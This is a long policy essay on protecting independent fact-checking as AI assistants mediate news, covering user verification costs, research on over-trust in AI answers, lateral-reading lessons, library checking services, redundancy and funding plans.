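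In Switzerland, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without pages from sites that had opted out. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but it made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research when major publishers were missing. This is reassuring about well-known facts, which appear on many sites, but much less so about recent events such as last week's council meeting, which a model can learn about only by retrieving a recent page.

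Page-level controls will allow a much better test. From March 2027, a newspaper group could sort its stories by topic and withhold a random half of the topics from Google's AI features for three months. It should assign whole topics, because two stories about the same vote would otherwise substitute for each other. Its visitor records would show whether the withheld stories gained readers. An outside auditor could ask Google the same questions about both halves and record the sources and errors in its answers. If the withheld stories gained no readers and the answers got worse, opting out would have helped nobody, though the threat of it might still help publishers negotiate payment.

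Until somebody runs that test, publishers can decide page by page what to keep out of the summaries. A correction, a fact-check or a short report of a council vote does the most good when it reaches everyone, and it probably earns little. An investigation that took three months has to bring in subscribers, so a paper has more reason to keep it out. The council should leave its minutes open to every crawler, since it doesn't depend on readers for income.

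## Helping people check answers themselves

Even if the council keeps its minutes public, most residents will never read them. That is usually sensible, because checking takes time and many mistakes do little harm.

### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, L is what the mistake would cost, and c is the cost of the time.

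Suppose an assistant tells a 71-year-old man that his parking permit costs $60. If it has missed an exemption, he will pay $20 too much. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a mistake and a 90 percent chance that checking would reveal it, checking saves him $1.80 on average. If he values his time at $15 an hour, a six-minute check costs him $1.50, so it is just worth making. But if the clerk would charge him the right fee whatever he believed, the mistake would lose him nothing and he wouldn't need to check.

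If a mistake about mixing two medicines would cost him the equivalent of $10,000, though, even a 1 percent chance of error makes checking the answer worth $90, or six hours of his time. Calling a pharmacist to check takes only five minutes of that time.

Checking every answer would be irrational, because someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day would spend two hours finding about two mistakes, which mostly wouldn't matter. People don't know p, the chance that an answer is wrong, but they should assume it is higher for local or recent matters and for rules that may have exceptions. The formula leaves out the benefit to other people when someone reports an error, so residents who follow it will check a little less than would be best for the town.

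### What makes people trust a wrong answer

People often judge an answer by how it sounds. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. People with access to the AI also fact-checked less and did worse overall, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026).

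Citations raise trust whether or not they support the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some people got links taken at random from other participants' questions, and they still trusted the answers more than people who saw no links did. Relevant links raised trust further, but five links raised it no more than one did. Even the relevant links came from a web search run after ChatGPT had written its answer, so none of them was its source.

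Participants checked links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, even though just holding the mouse over a link counted as a check. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

### Whether relying on AI weakens the skill

The most direct test of lost skill is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The AI's help raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

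The study had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the fall. People's judgments at the start of each session, before they used the AI, are a better measure of lasting skill. The accuracy of those judgments fell by 6.8 points, but the true change could be anything from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI weakened anyone's skill, but it suggests that the conversations taught people very little about judging the next story. Even so, Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them.

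Adhikari (2026) argues in *Doom Researching* that fluent answers can make people feel they know more than they do, and suggests having them explain a point in their own words. This theory has no data behind it so far. Rani and colleagues found that people caught more fakes on their own after conversations in which the AI had asked guiding questions. But those people had also done better before the conversations, so the AI may have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at the task.

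Three sessions are not heavy use, and the evidence on heavy use is mostly correlational. Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people in the UK found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced it. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the fall.

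### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Talking with an AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it responded with evidence to the reasons they gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

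To find out why this worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two more experiments with 2,193 US adults, changing one feature at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026). The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. They suggest that a person with the same evidence to hand might be as persuasive.

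The advantage of AI conversations over ordinary teaching may be temporary. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Talking with an AI reduced the belief more than reading a textbook passage did, immediately and ten days later. After two months the two methods were equally effective, and both groups still believed the myth less than people who had chatted with an AI about something else.

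AI conversations also help when little is known about an event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested them within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief in people's own theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, while a list of known facts reduced it by only about 1. Evidence from one to two months later was mixed on whether people had become more sceptical about other conspiracy theories.

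These results are compatible with the study of lost skill, because people can remember why one story was false without getting better at judging the next. According to Carnegie Mellon University, some teachers already use the debunking chatbot to teach critical thinking. They should test whether pupils can then judge a new claim without the chatbot.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that the method can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory when the AI is told to argue for it. A warning may offer some protection. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that makers or users can prompt an AI to persuade, and that it may present evidence selectively. The warning cut the change in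 political attitudes by 48 percent without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. They did not test whether the warning would also make people resist accurate corrections.

### Reading what others say about a page

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about it. Professional fact-checkers do this routinely, while historians and students are more likely to stay on the page and judge it by its contents. Suppose an assistant cites a page about sweeteners from the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health. A lateral reader would look up what others say about the institute instead of relying on that description.

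1. Before reading the page closely, open a new tab.
2. Search for the institute's name together with a word such as "funding".
3. Look down the whole list of results before clicking, and pass over the institute's own pages.
4. Read what two or three unconnected sources say about it.
5. Go back to the page if it still seems reliable, or look for a better source for the claim.

Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that a few seconds of searching would show that large food companies back the institute. Its web address ends in .org, which many guides treat as a sign of reliability, but anyone can buy a .org address.

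Classroom trials show that pupils can learn the habit of checking sources. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 US high school students who took six lessons with 228 who had their usual government classes. Those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. According to Andrews, they did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. Google's charitable arm paid for the study.

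A larger Canadian programme had similar results. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, studied 2,278 pupils and compared 316 of them with 287 who had the same teachers but not the lessons. Pupils who had the lessons used lateral reading more, and those who took a later test had kept their gains. Before the lessons, pupils often said they favoured some of these strategies but rarely used them.

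Teachers should therefore watch whether students check information instead of asking them if they do. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, students rated how often they checked information with another source at 3.8 out of 5 both before and after the lessons. These trials tested how students judged websites, so it isn't certain that the habit carries over to AI answers.

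### When searching makes things worse

Telling people to "look it up" can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news stories, some after being encouraged to search online. Searching made people 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false story as true. In one experiment, people judged a story before and after searching. Of those who had first called a false story false, 17.6 percent called it true after searching.

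The last experiment recorded the Google results people saw. Those who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false stories than people who hadn't been told to search, but those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to. This is a correlation, because the results depended on what people typed. Searches that used a false story's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. For a false story that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 percent of the time, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" never did.

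Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment, compared with 5.7 for false ones. If 900 of 1,000 stories are true, searching for all of them would lead to about 65 more correct judgments and 6 more wrong ones. If someone searches only for suspicious stories and half of them are false, 1,000 searches would lead to about 36 more correct judgments and 29 more wrong ones, a small net benefit.

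Other research found that searching helped. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after looking for information about them. Heavy coverage of Covid may help explain this result, though Aslett and colleagues still found harm from searching about Covid stories in June 2020.

Lessons should therefore cover how to search. Students should describe the event in plain words, leave out the story's unusual phrases, and check who runs the sites in the results. They should also learn that "I couldn't find out" is an acceptable conclusion when only unknown sites repeat a claim. The same advice probably applies when students ask an assistant, since it may search for the phrase "engineered famine" if their question includes it.

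### Changing the assistant instead of the user

Better design could help people who never take a lesson. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people AI answers about three science articles and asked them to mark each one right or wrong. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs copied from it, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. Judging from the published averages, people caught about 74 percent of the wrong answers with the full article, 81 percent with the paragraphs and only 40 percent with the explanation.

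| Design | Evidence | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting passages from the source | People caught about 81% of wrong answers | 33 seconds per answer, against 46 with the full article, but they rejected more correct answers |
| Adding an AI explanation | People caught about 40% of wrong answers | Only 25 seconds, but too much trust |
| Giving the case for and against | Less over-reliance than a one-sided explanation, but no clear advantage over search results | More to read |
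| Stating uncertainty | People accepted fewer AI answers and got more questions right | They may reject good answers too |
| Prompting a check on high-stakes questions | These experiments didn't test it, but a general warning roughly halved political persuasion | An interruption |

Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify the answers, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people did best with the full article, although their advantage over those who saw quoted passages could have been chance. Readers can use a passage to check that the answer matches the article, but not that the article is right.

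The evidence on giving both sides comes from Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), who had 80 people judge claims with the help of ChatGPT's explanations, search results or both. One AI wrote the arguments for both sides, so the study did not test the effect of showing people two real sources that disagree. An assistant that quoted the newspaper's $60 beside the $40 in the minutes would give the 71-year-old man a specific reason to look further, but researchers still need to test this.

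Warnings and statements of uncertainty can make people more suspicious without making them better at judging answers. In a study of 400 people, Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and hiding the final answer. These changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally didn't help people tell it from good advice.

On this evidence, quoting the source is the best choice if a program copies the words from the page so that the AI can't reword them. Quoting also makes more checks worthwhile. Using the earlier figures for error and the value of time, a six-minute check is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost about $17 or more. For a 33-second check that catches 81 percent of mistakes, that threshold falls below $2. Companies should show prompts only for questions about health, money, voting and the law, because people will learn to ignore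 a prompt that appears on every answer.

### What libraries can do for everyone else

Some people will never learn to read laterally, because they are ill, busy, unsure of the language or not interested. They need someone to check for them. The New York Public Library has answered questions by telephone since the 1960s, and a smaller library could offer a similar service for checking AI answers. A resident would phone, text or bring a printout, and get a short reply with a copy of the relevant record and its date.

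If a typical check takes six minutes, a librarian who spends ten hours a week on the service could do about 100 a week. At $35 an hour, each check would cost $3.50. Difficult questions will take much longer, so the library should prioritize those where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a question about a benefit deadline or an eviction notice. Medical questions should go to a pharmacist or nurse. Librarians should find the record themselves instead of asking a second AI assistant, which may repeat the first one's mistake.

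The library can also publish answers to common questions, after removing anything that identifies the person who asked. If three people over 70 ask about the parking permit in one week, a notice at the front desk and on the library's website would help many others who didn't think to ask. Each notice needs a date and a link to the council minutes, and somebody has to review the notice when the council next votes on fees.

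The library can put links to council records, court forms and the election office on the opening screen of its public computers, so people don't have to search for them. It should also correct its teaching materials. Andrews reports that some college library websites still recommend .org addresses as a sign of credibility, and a reader who follows that advice will trust the sweetener page.

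## Choosing and monitoring a set of policies

A library can correct its teaching materials for free, but a government or foundation that wants to protect fact-checking across a country has to choose among measures that cost millions. Most are already familiar, including collective licensing of news to AI companies. *Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, adds a standard "nutrition label" showing where an AI news answer came from. The costs below are rough yearly estimates for a country of ten million people.

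| Measure | What it protects | Rough cost | Time to effect | Evidence | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters for uncovered councils | New firsthand records | $14.8m for 200 | A year | Fair on the harm from closures, but nobody has tested new posts | Whoever picks the newsrooms |
| Grants to reference works | Up-to-date summaries and citations | $1m per work | 1–2 years | Thin | A ministry that is the only funder |
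| Fact-checking fund | Published checks | $0.3m per organisation | Months | Good on beliefs, weak on reach | A dominant contributor |
| Archive copies in three organisations | Old records | $1.5m | Months | Strong | A holder that quietly removes pages |
| Public records open to all crawlers | A second route to the records | Almost nothing | Weeks | Little measured, but hard to dispute | Operators of bots that overload small sites |
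| Conduct requirements | Links, fair ranking and opt-outs | $1.2m in regulator's staff | 1–2 years | Too new to judge | Officials who want critics ranked lower |
| Shared search index | Routes outside the largest company | $1.3m contribution | 3 years or more | Thin | The index's operator |
| Collective licensing | Publishers' income | Mostly paid by AI companies | 2–3 years | Weak | Large publishers that take most of the money |
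| Labels on AI news | Users' judgement | Little | A year | Weak | Companies that want answers to look sounder |
| Lessons in lateral reading | The skill of checking | $0.5m | A school year | Good for websites, untested for AI answers | A ministry that teaches distrust of its critics |
| Library checking service | People who can't check | $1.1m for 60 libraries | Months | Untested | Anyone who obtains residents' questions |
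| Audits and drills | Knowledge of what is failing | $1m | Months | Good at finding errors, weaker at fixing them | An auditor who picks convenient questions |

A government should open public records to every crawler immediately, because doing so costs so little. After that, it should give priority to preventing permanent losses. Nobody can recreate a meeting that no outsider attended or recover a deleted page that no archive copied, but a school that doesn't teach lateral reading this year can teach it next year. Labels can wait until somebody has tested them, because they might make people trust AI answers more, as even random links did with ChatGPT's answers.

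### Why another path may add little

Different ways of checking a claim can all fail at once, just as archive copies can. Suppose a resident has three ways to check a council vote, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a company that hosts all three websites, all three fail together about 5 percent of the time, or roughly fifty times as often.

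Engineers call this the beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes it as the most basic model of shared failures. It assumes that the shared cause always disables every component, which is slightly pessimistic. The chance that all n paths fail is

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

where s is the chance of the shared cause (5 percent) and q is the chance that a path fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Here q has to be about 5.3 percent for each path to fail 10 percent of the time overall.

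| Number of paths | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

Adding a fourth path on the same host lowers the risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Moving one of the three existing paths to a separate host lowers it from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, even if that path still fails 10 percent of the time. The move would be better value even if it cost 300 times as much as the extra path. Before paying for anything new, a funder should check whether the existing paths share a host, index or funder.

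An AI assistant and the news sites used to check it may share a host, which is easy to overlook. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and the news sites Axios and Politico, according to Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025). Someone who doubted a ChatGPT answer that morning might have been unable to check it on those news sites. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to an internal file that had grown too large for its software.

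Losing a shared funder usually does more lasting harm than losing a host. OpenAI fixed the routing error that disrupted ChatGPT in September 2026 in about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua, but a reference work that closes may never reopen. The publisher of *Den Danske Ordbog*, a free online Danish dictionary, asked the state for 6.4 million kroner for 2026 and 8.2 million for 2027, and warned that work would stop without enough money. doi.dk's *Nødlidende onlineordbog blev ikke reddet af finanslov som håbet* reports that the state budget did not include the money. Politicians later found 3.5 million a year for three years from gambling profits, according to doi.dk's *Nødlidende ordbog får saltvandsindsprøjtning på ti millioner*. A foundation would do better to become an additional funder of the existing dictionary before starting another one.

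### How other services plan for failure

Planners in other fields choose backups that fail for different reasons. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, advises households to have cards from two networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, and a mobile payment service that runs on different infrastructure. It also suggests keeping 1,000 kronor in cash per adult, enough for about a week's essentials. Its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) recommends spending cash regularly in normal times, because this keeps the cash system running. Local papers and library reference desks likewise may not be there in an emergency if nobody uses them the rest of the year.

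Phone networks, banks and power grids get precise time from navigation satellites. *Resilient PNT* (2026), a slide deck on backups for satellite navigation, reports that 97 percent of the UK's critical infrastructure depends on satellite signals. A second satellite system would help if the first broke down, but a severe solar storm could disrupt both. The UK therefore plans six ground-based transmitters linked by optical fibre, according to ION Newsletter's *National Security Matters* (2026). Similarly, a second AI assistant that uses the same search index as the first could fail along with it, so a reporter in the public gallery is a more independent backup.

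The UK can also justify the price. Its Treasury has approved more than £450 million for 2025–2030, and officials estimate that a week without satellite signals would cost £7.4 billion. The spending pays for itself if it has at least a 6 percent chance of preventing one such week. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the loss of independent checking, so any budget for protecting it depends more on judgement.

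### A plan for ten million people

Suppose a country of ten million people has 300 municipalities, and no independent reporter attends council meetings in 100 of them. One company dominates search, courts enforce contracts, and wages match the US figures used earlier. The government has $25 million a year to spend, or $2.50 per person.

Sweden, which has slightly more people, has a news support budget of 977 million kronor for 2026, according to *Det nya mediestödets effekter* (2026), a review by the country's media agency, Mediemyndigheten. At ten kronor to the dollar, that is about $98 million, nearly four times the budget here.

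| Use ($ million a year) | Main plan | If assistants are very accurate | If the government can't be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and their editors | 14.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Conduct requirements and shared index | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference works | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Library checks and lessons | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Archives | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Audits and drills | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
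| Total | 25.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Reporters get 59 percent of the main budget because the 100 councils that no reporter covers are a shared cause of failure. If a council's minutes leave something out, the encyclopedia, the archive and every assistant will leave it out too. The money pays for two reporters per council and one editor for every ten reporters. In Sweden, 227 million kronor pays for 401 projects, nearly all covering places with little journalism. That is about $57,000 per project, so $65,000 per reporter is realistic.

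The fact-checking money gives four organisations $300,000 each and adds $400,000 a year to their reserves. After a little over two years, those reserves would cover nine months of costs. The $2 million for reference works would support two works on the scale of the Danish dictionary. The $500,000 for lessons pays for training and materials, since schools already pay their teachers. Sweden's government gives its media agency only 2 million kronor a year for media literacy with a focus on AI, according to the culture ministry (Kulturdepartementet, 2025).

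An obvious weakness of this plan is that one government pays for nearly everything. Two funds with separate boards would reduce the danger. One could draw on the state budget and the other on a levy on large gateways, and each could pay for one of the two reporters in every council. If a minister froze the first fund, each council would still have a reporter. A parliament could still abolish both funds, so foundations should pay part of the cost wherever they can.

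### When the assumptions change

Suppose audits show that assistants' error rate has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent. A six-minute check would then be worth making only if a mistake would cost at least about $167, instead of $17. Libraries could concentrate on questions about topics such as evictions and benefits. The $1 million they saved would pay for 13 more reporters, who would still be needed to attend meetings however accurate the assistants became.

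The rest of the budget should stay much the same. Cutting the audits would be especially unwise, because people would trust the assistants more, and a company can still change an assistant's instructions in an afternoon.

The policies need to change much more if the government is untrustworthy. The last column assumes that the state pays nothing and that foundations and small donors at home and abroad raise $10 million, which pays for only 50 reporters. Archives get more so they can keep copies in several other countries, out of reach of a domestic court order. There is no regulator's unit, because an official with power over search rankings could use it to bury critics. The $500,000 left for routes pays for mirror sites and offline copies. Such governments often restrict foreign donations too, which makes domestic donors valuable even if they give little.

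### Objections to intervening

Critics of subsidies argue that they prop up institutions people have already left, and some evidence supports this. Seven large groups got about 75 percent of Sweden's support in 2024–2026. In the UK, one publisher, Reach, got 83 of the 165 publicly funded local democracy reporters, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Local Broadcasting*). PINF's *Rethinking the BBC’s Role in Local News* calls that scheme "more of a sticking plaster than a cure". About 60 percent of the outlets that reported on their use of Sweden's 2024 support said it had let them keep staff or avoid cuts, which is consistent with the critics' argument.

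But a reporter's account of a vote also helps people who never read the paper, because an assistant, an encyclopedia or a rival candidate can use it. A small paper in Hofors, Sweden, told the media agency that it now attends every council meeting there, which no journalist did before. Funders should therefore pay for coverage of particular councils instead of supporting news titles, and let new outlets compete for the work. Sweden's rules make that difficult. To qualify for support, an outlet generally needs at least two full-time editorial staff and either 3,000 regular users or 1,500 paying subscribers, and only one new outlet has qualified since the system began in 2024.

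The danger of political control is harder to address. Swedish law bars the state, municipalities and public broadcasters from receiving the support (Svensk författningssamling, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2023:664) om mediestöd*, 2025), so a council can't use it to fund its own newspaper. But the board that awards the money still has to use its judgement. It refused the three largest national papers that applied, because they didn't need the money, and turned down publications that consisted mainly of opinion. Both decisions seem reasonable, but a hostile board could use the same discretion against a critical paper.

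Fixed formulas give governments less room to use funding to punish critical newsrooms. Sweden now calculates support from editorial costs and user engagement, according to Nordicom, a Nordic media research centre. Private funders, such as advertisers and platforms, can also punish newsrooms that criticise them. The best protection is to have several funders with different interests. Where courts won't enforce the rules, opponents of state funding are right that newsrooms should refuse it.

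Regulation can entrench large companies when it imposes the same fixed cost on everyone, since a company with billions in revenue can easily afford a compliance team that would bankrupt a start-up. Conduct requirements largely avoid this problem because they bind one designated company. Collective licensing is more likely to cause it. If every assistant's developer had to pay $5 million for news, Google and OpenAI would pay and a small rival might close. Fees should therefore be a percentage of revenue, with an exemption for small companies.

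The most serious objection is that competition among assistants may be enough. IPPR's test of 100 news queries gives this objection some support. ChatGPT and Gemini did not use the BBC in any of their answers, but Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5 percent of the queries they answered and Perplexity for 36 percent. Someone who uses two assistants may therefore see sources that one of them leaves out. ChatGPT's share of visits also fell considerably in a year, without any new rule.

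However, each assistant in that test relied heavily on a few outlets. On average, 34 percent of an assistant's journalistic citations went to a single news brand, according to *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026). More importantly, competing assistants can all depend on the same reporting without any of them paying for it. If one assistant funded a reporter in an uncovered town, its rivals could summarise her stories the same day. Competition is a good remedy for dependence on one gateway, but it won't fund a reporter to sit in the public gallery. *From Crisis to Renewal*, a European policy brief from interface, similarly recommends starting with competition measures and adding public funding for journalism. The slides on satellite backups also list "the market will provide" among seven policy myths.

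### Indicators that should trigger action

Sweden's experience shows why governments have to choose indicators before they hand out money. Its reform aimed, as far as possible, for at least one viable local news outlet in every municipality. The number of municipalities without targeted support fell from 120 in 2023 to 59 in 2026, and nine of those 59 are large places that already have established coverage. But the media agency doesn't know which areas each outlet covers beyond those its grants pay for, so it can't use grant counts to tell which councils still lack a reporter or whether the reform met its aim.

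| Indicator | Act when | First response | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decisions with an outsider's firsthand account, in a random sample of 300 | Below 70% | Move reporters to the uncovered councils | A university |
| Claims that volunteers settle without their main assistant | 10 points below the first year | Use the logs to find and repair the broken step | The library association |
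| HHI by search index, for assistants and search engines together | Above 5,000 | Open the largest index's data or fund another | The competition authority |
| Largest original funder's share of a fact-checker's or reference work's income | Above 50%, with reserves for under nine months | Add a funder and build reserves | The national audit office |
| Assistants' error rate on events of the past year, compared with older events | 5 points higher | Find out which events have no public record | A consumer group |
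| Archived files that open and match their hashes, out of 100 | Any failure | Restore the file and test 1,000 more | A partner library abroad |

These thresholds are starting points, and a country should adjust them after the first year's results. The 10-point limit for the drill is about the smallest fall that a drill with 40 volunteers can reliably detect, and an HHI of 5,000 corresponds to two indexes with equal shares. Six bodies publish the results because a single publisher would be another shared cause of failure. The ministry that runs the programme shouldn't be one of them, since it would have to announce its own failures.

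Each threshold needs a named official who must, within a fixed time, say 90 days, either act or explain publicly why not. Otherwise a government can publish bad results every year and do nothing about them.

### A plan that exists only on paper

The US plan for a backup to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is an eight-year-old example of such a plan. In 2018 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for the system's timing signals by 2020, according to RNT Foundation's *National Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018). The law made this duty "subject to the availability of appropriations". RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) says that no administration has since asked for the money, and that what Congress provided went to studies and trials. The foundation campaigns for such backups,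 but a member of Congress also called this one "as-yet unimplemented" in an amendment proposed in June 2026 (Shreve, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

Sweden did better with card payments. Its central bank reached an agreement with companies in the payments market in October 2025, and on 1 July 2026 shoppers gained more ways to pay by card for essential goods when data connections fail, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The task was far smaller than building a navigation system, but the companies that had to do the work had agreed to it, and shoppers could use the result within nine months.

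A plan for independent checking that exists only on paper would probably have a strategy document, a committee and a series of pilot studies, but no money in next year's budget. Its deadlines would pass without anyone having to explain why. Its managers might report how many grants they had awarded without knowing which councils still had no reporter. An outsider can test the plan in an afternoon by asking who attended last week's council meeting in three randomly chosen towns, then asking the archive abroad for the minutes of the meeting before that.
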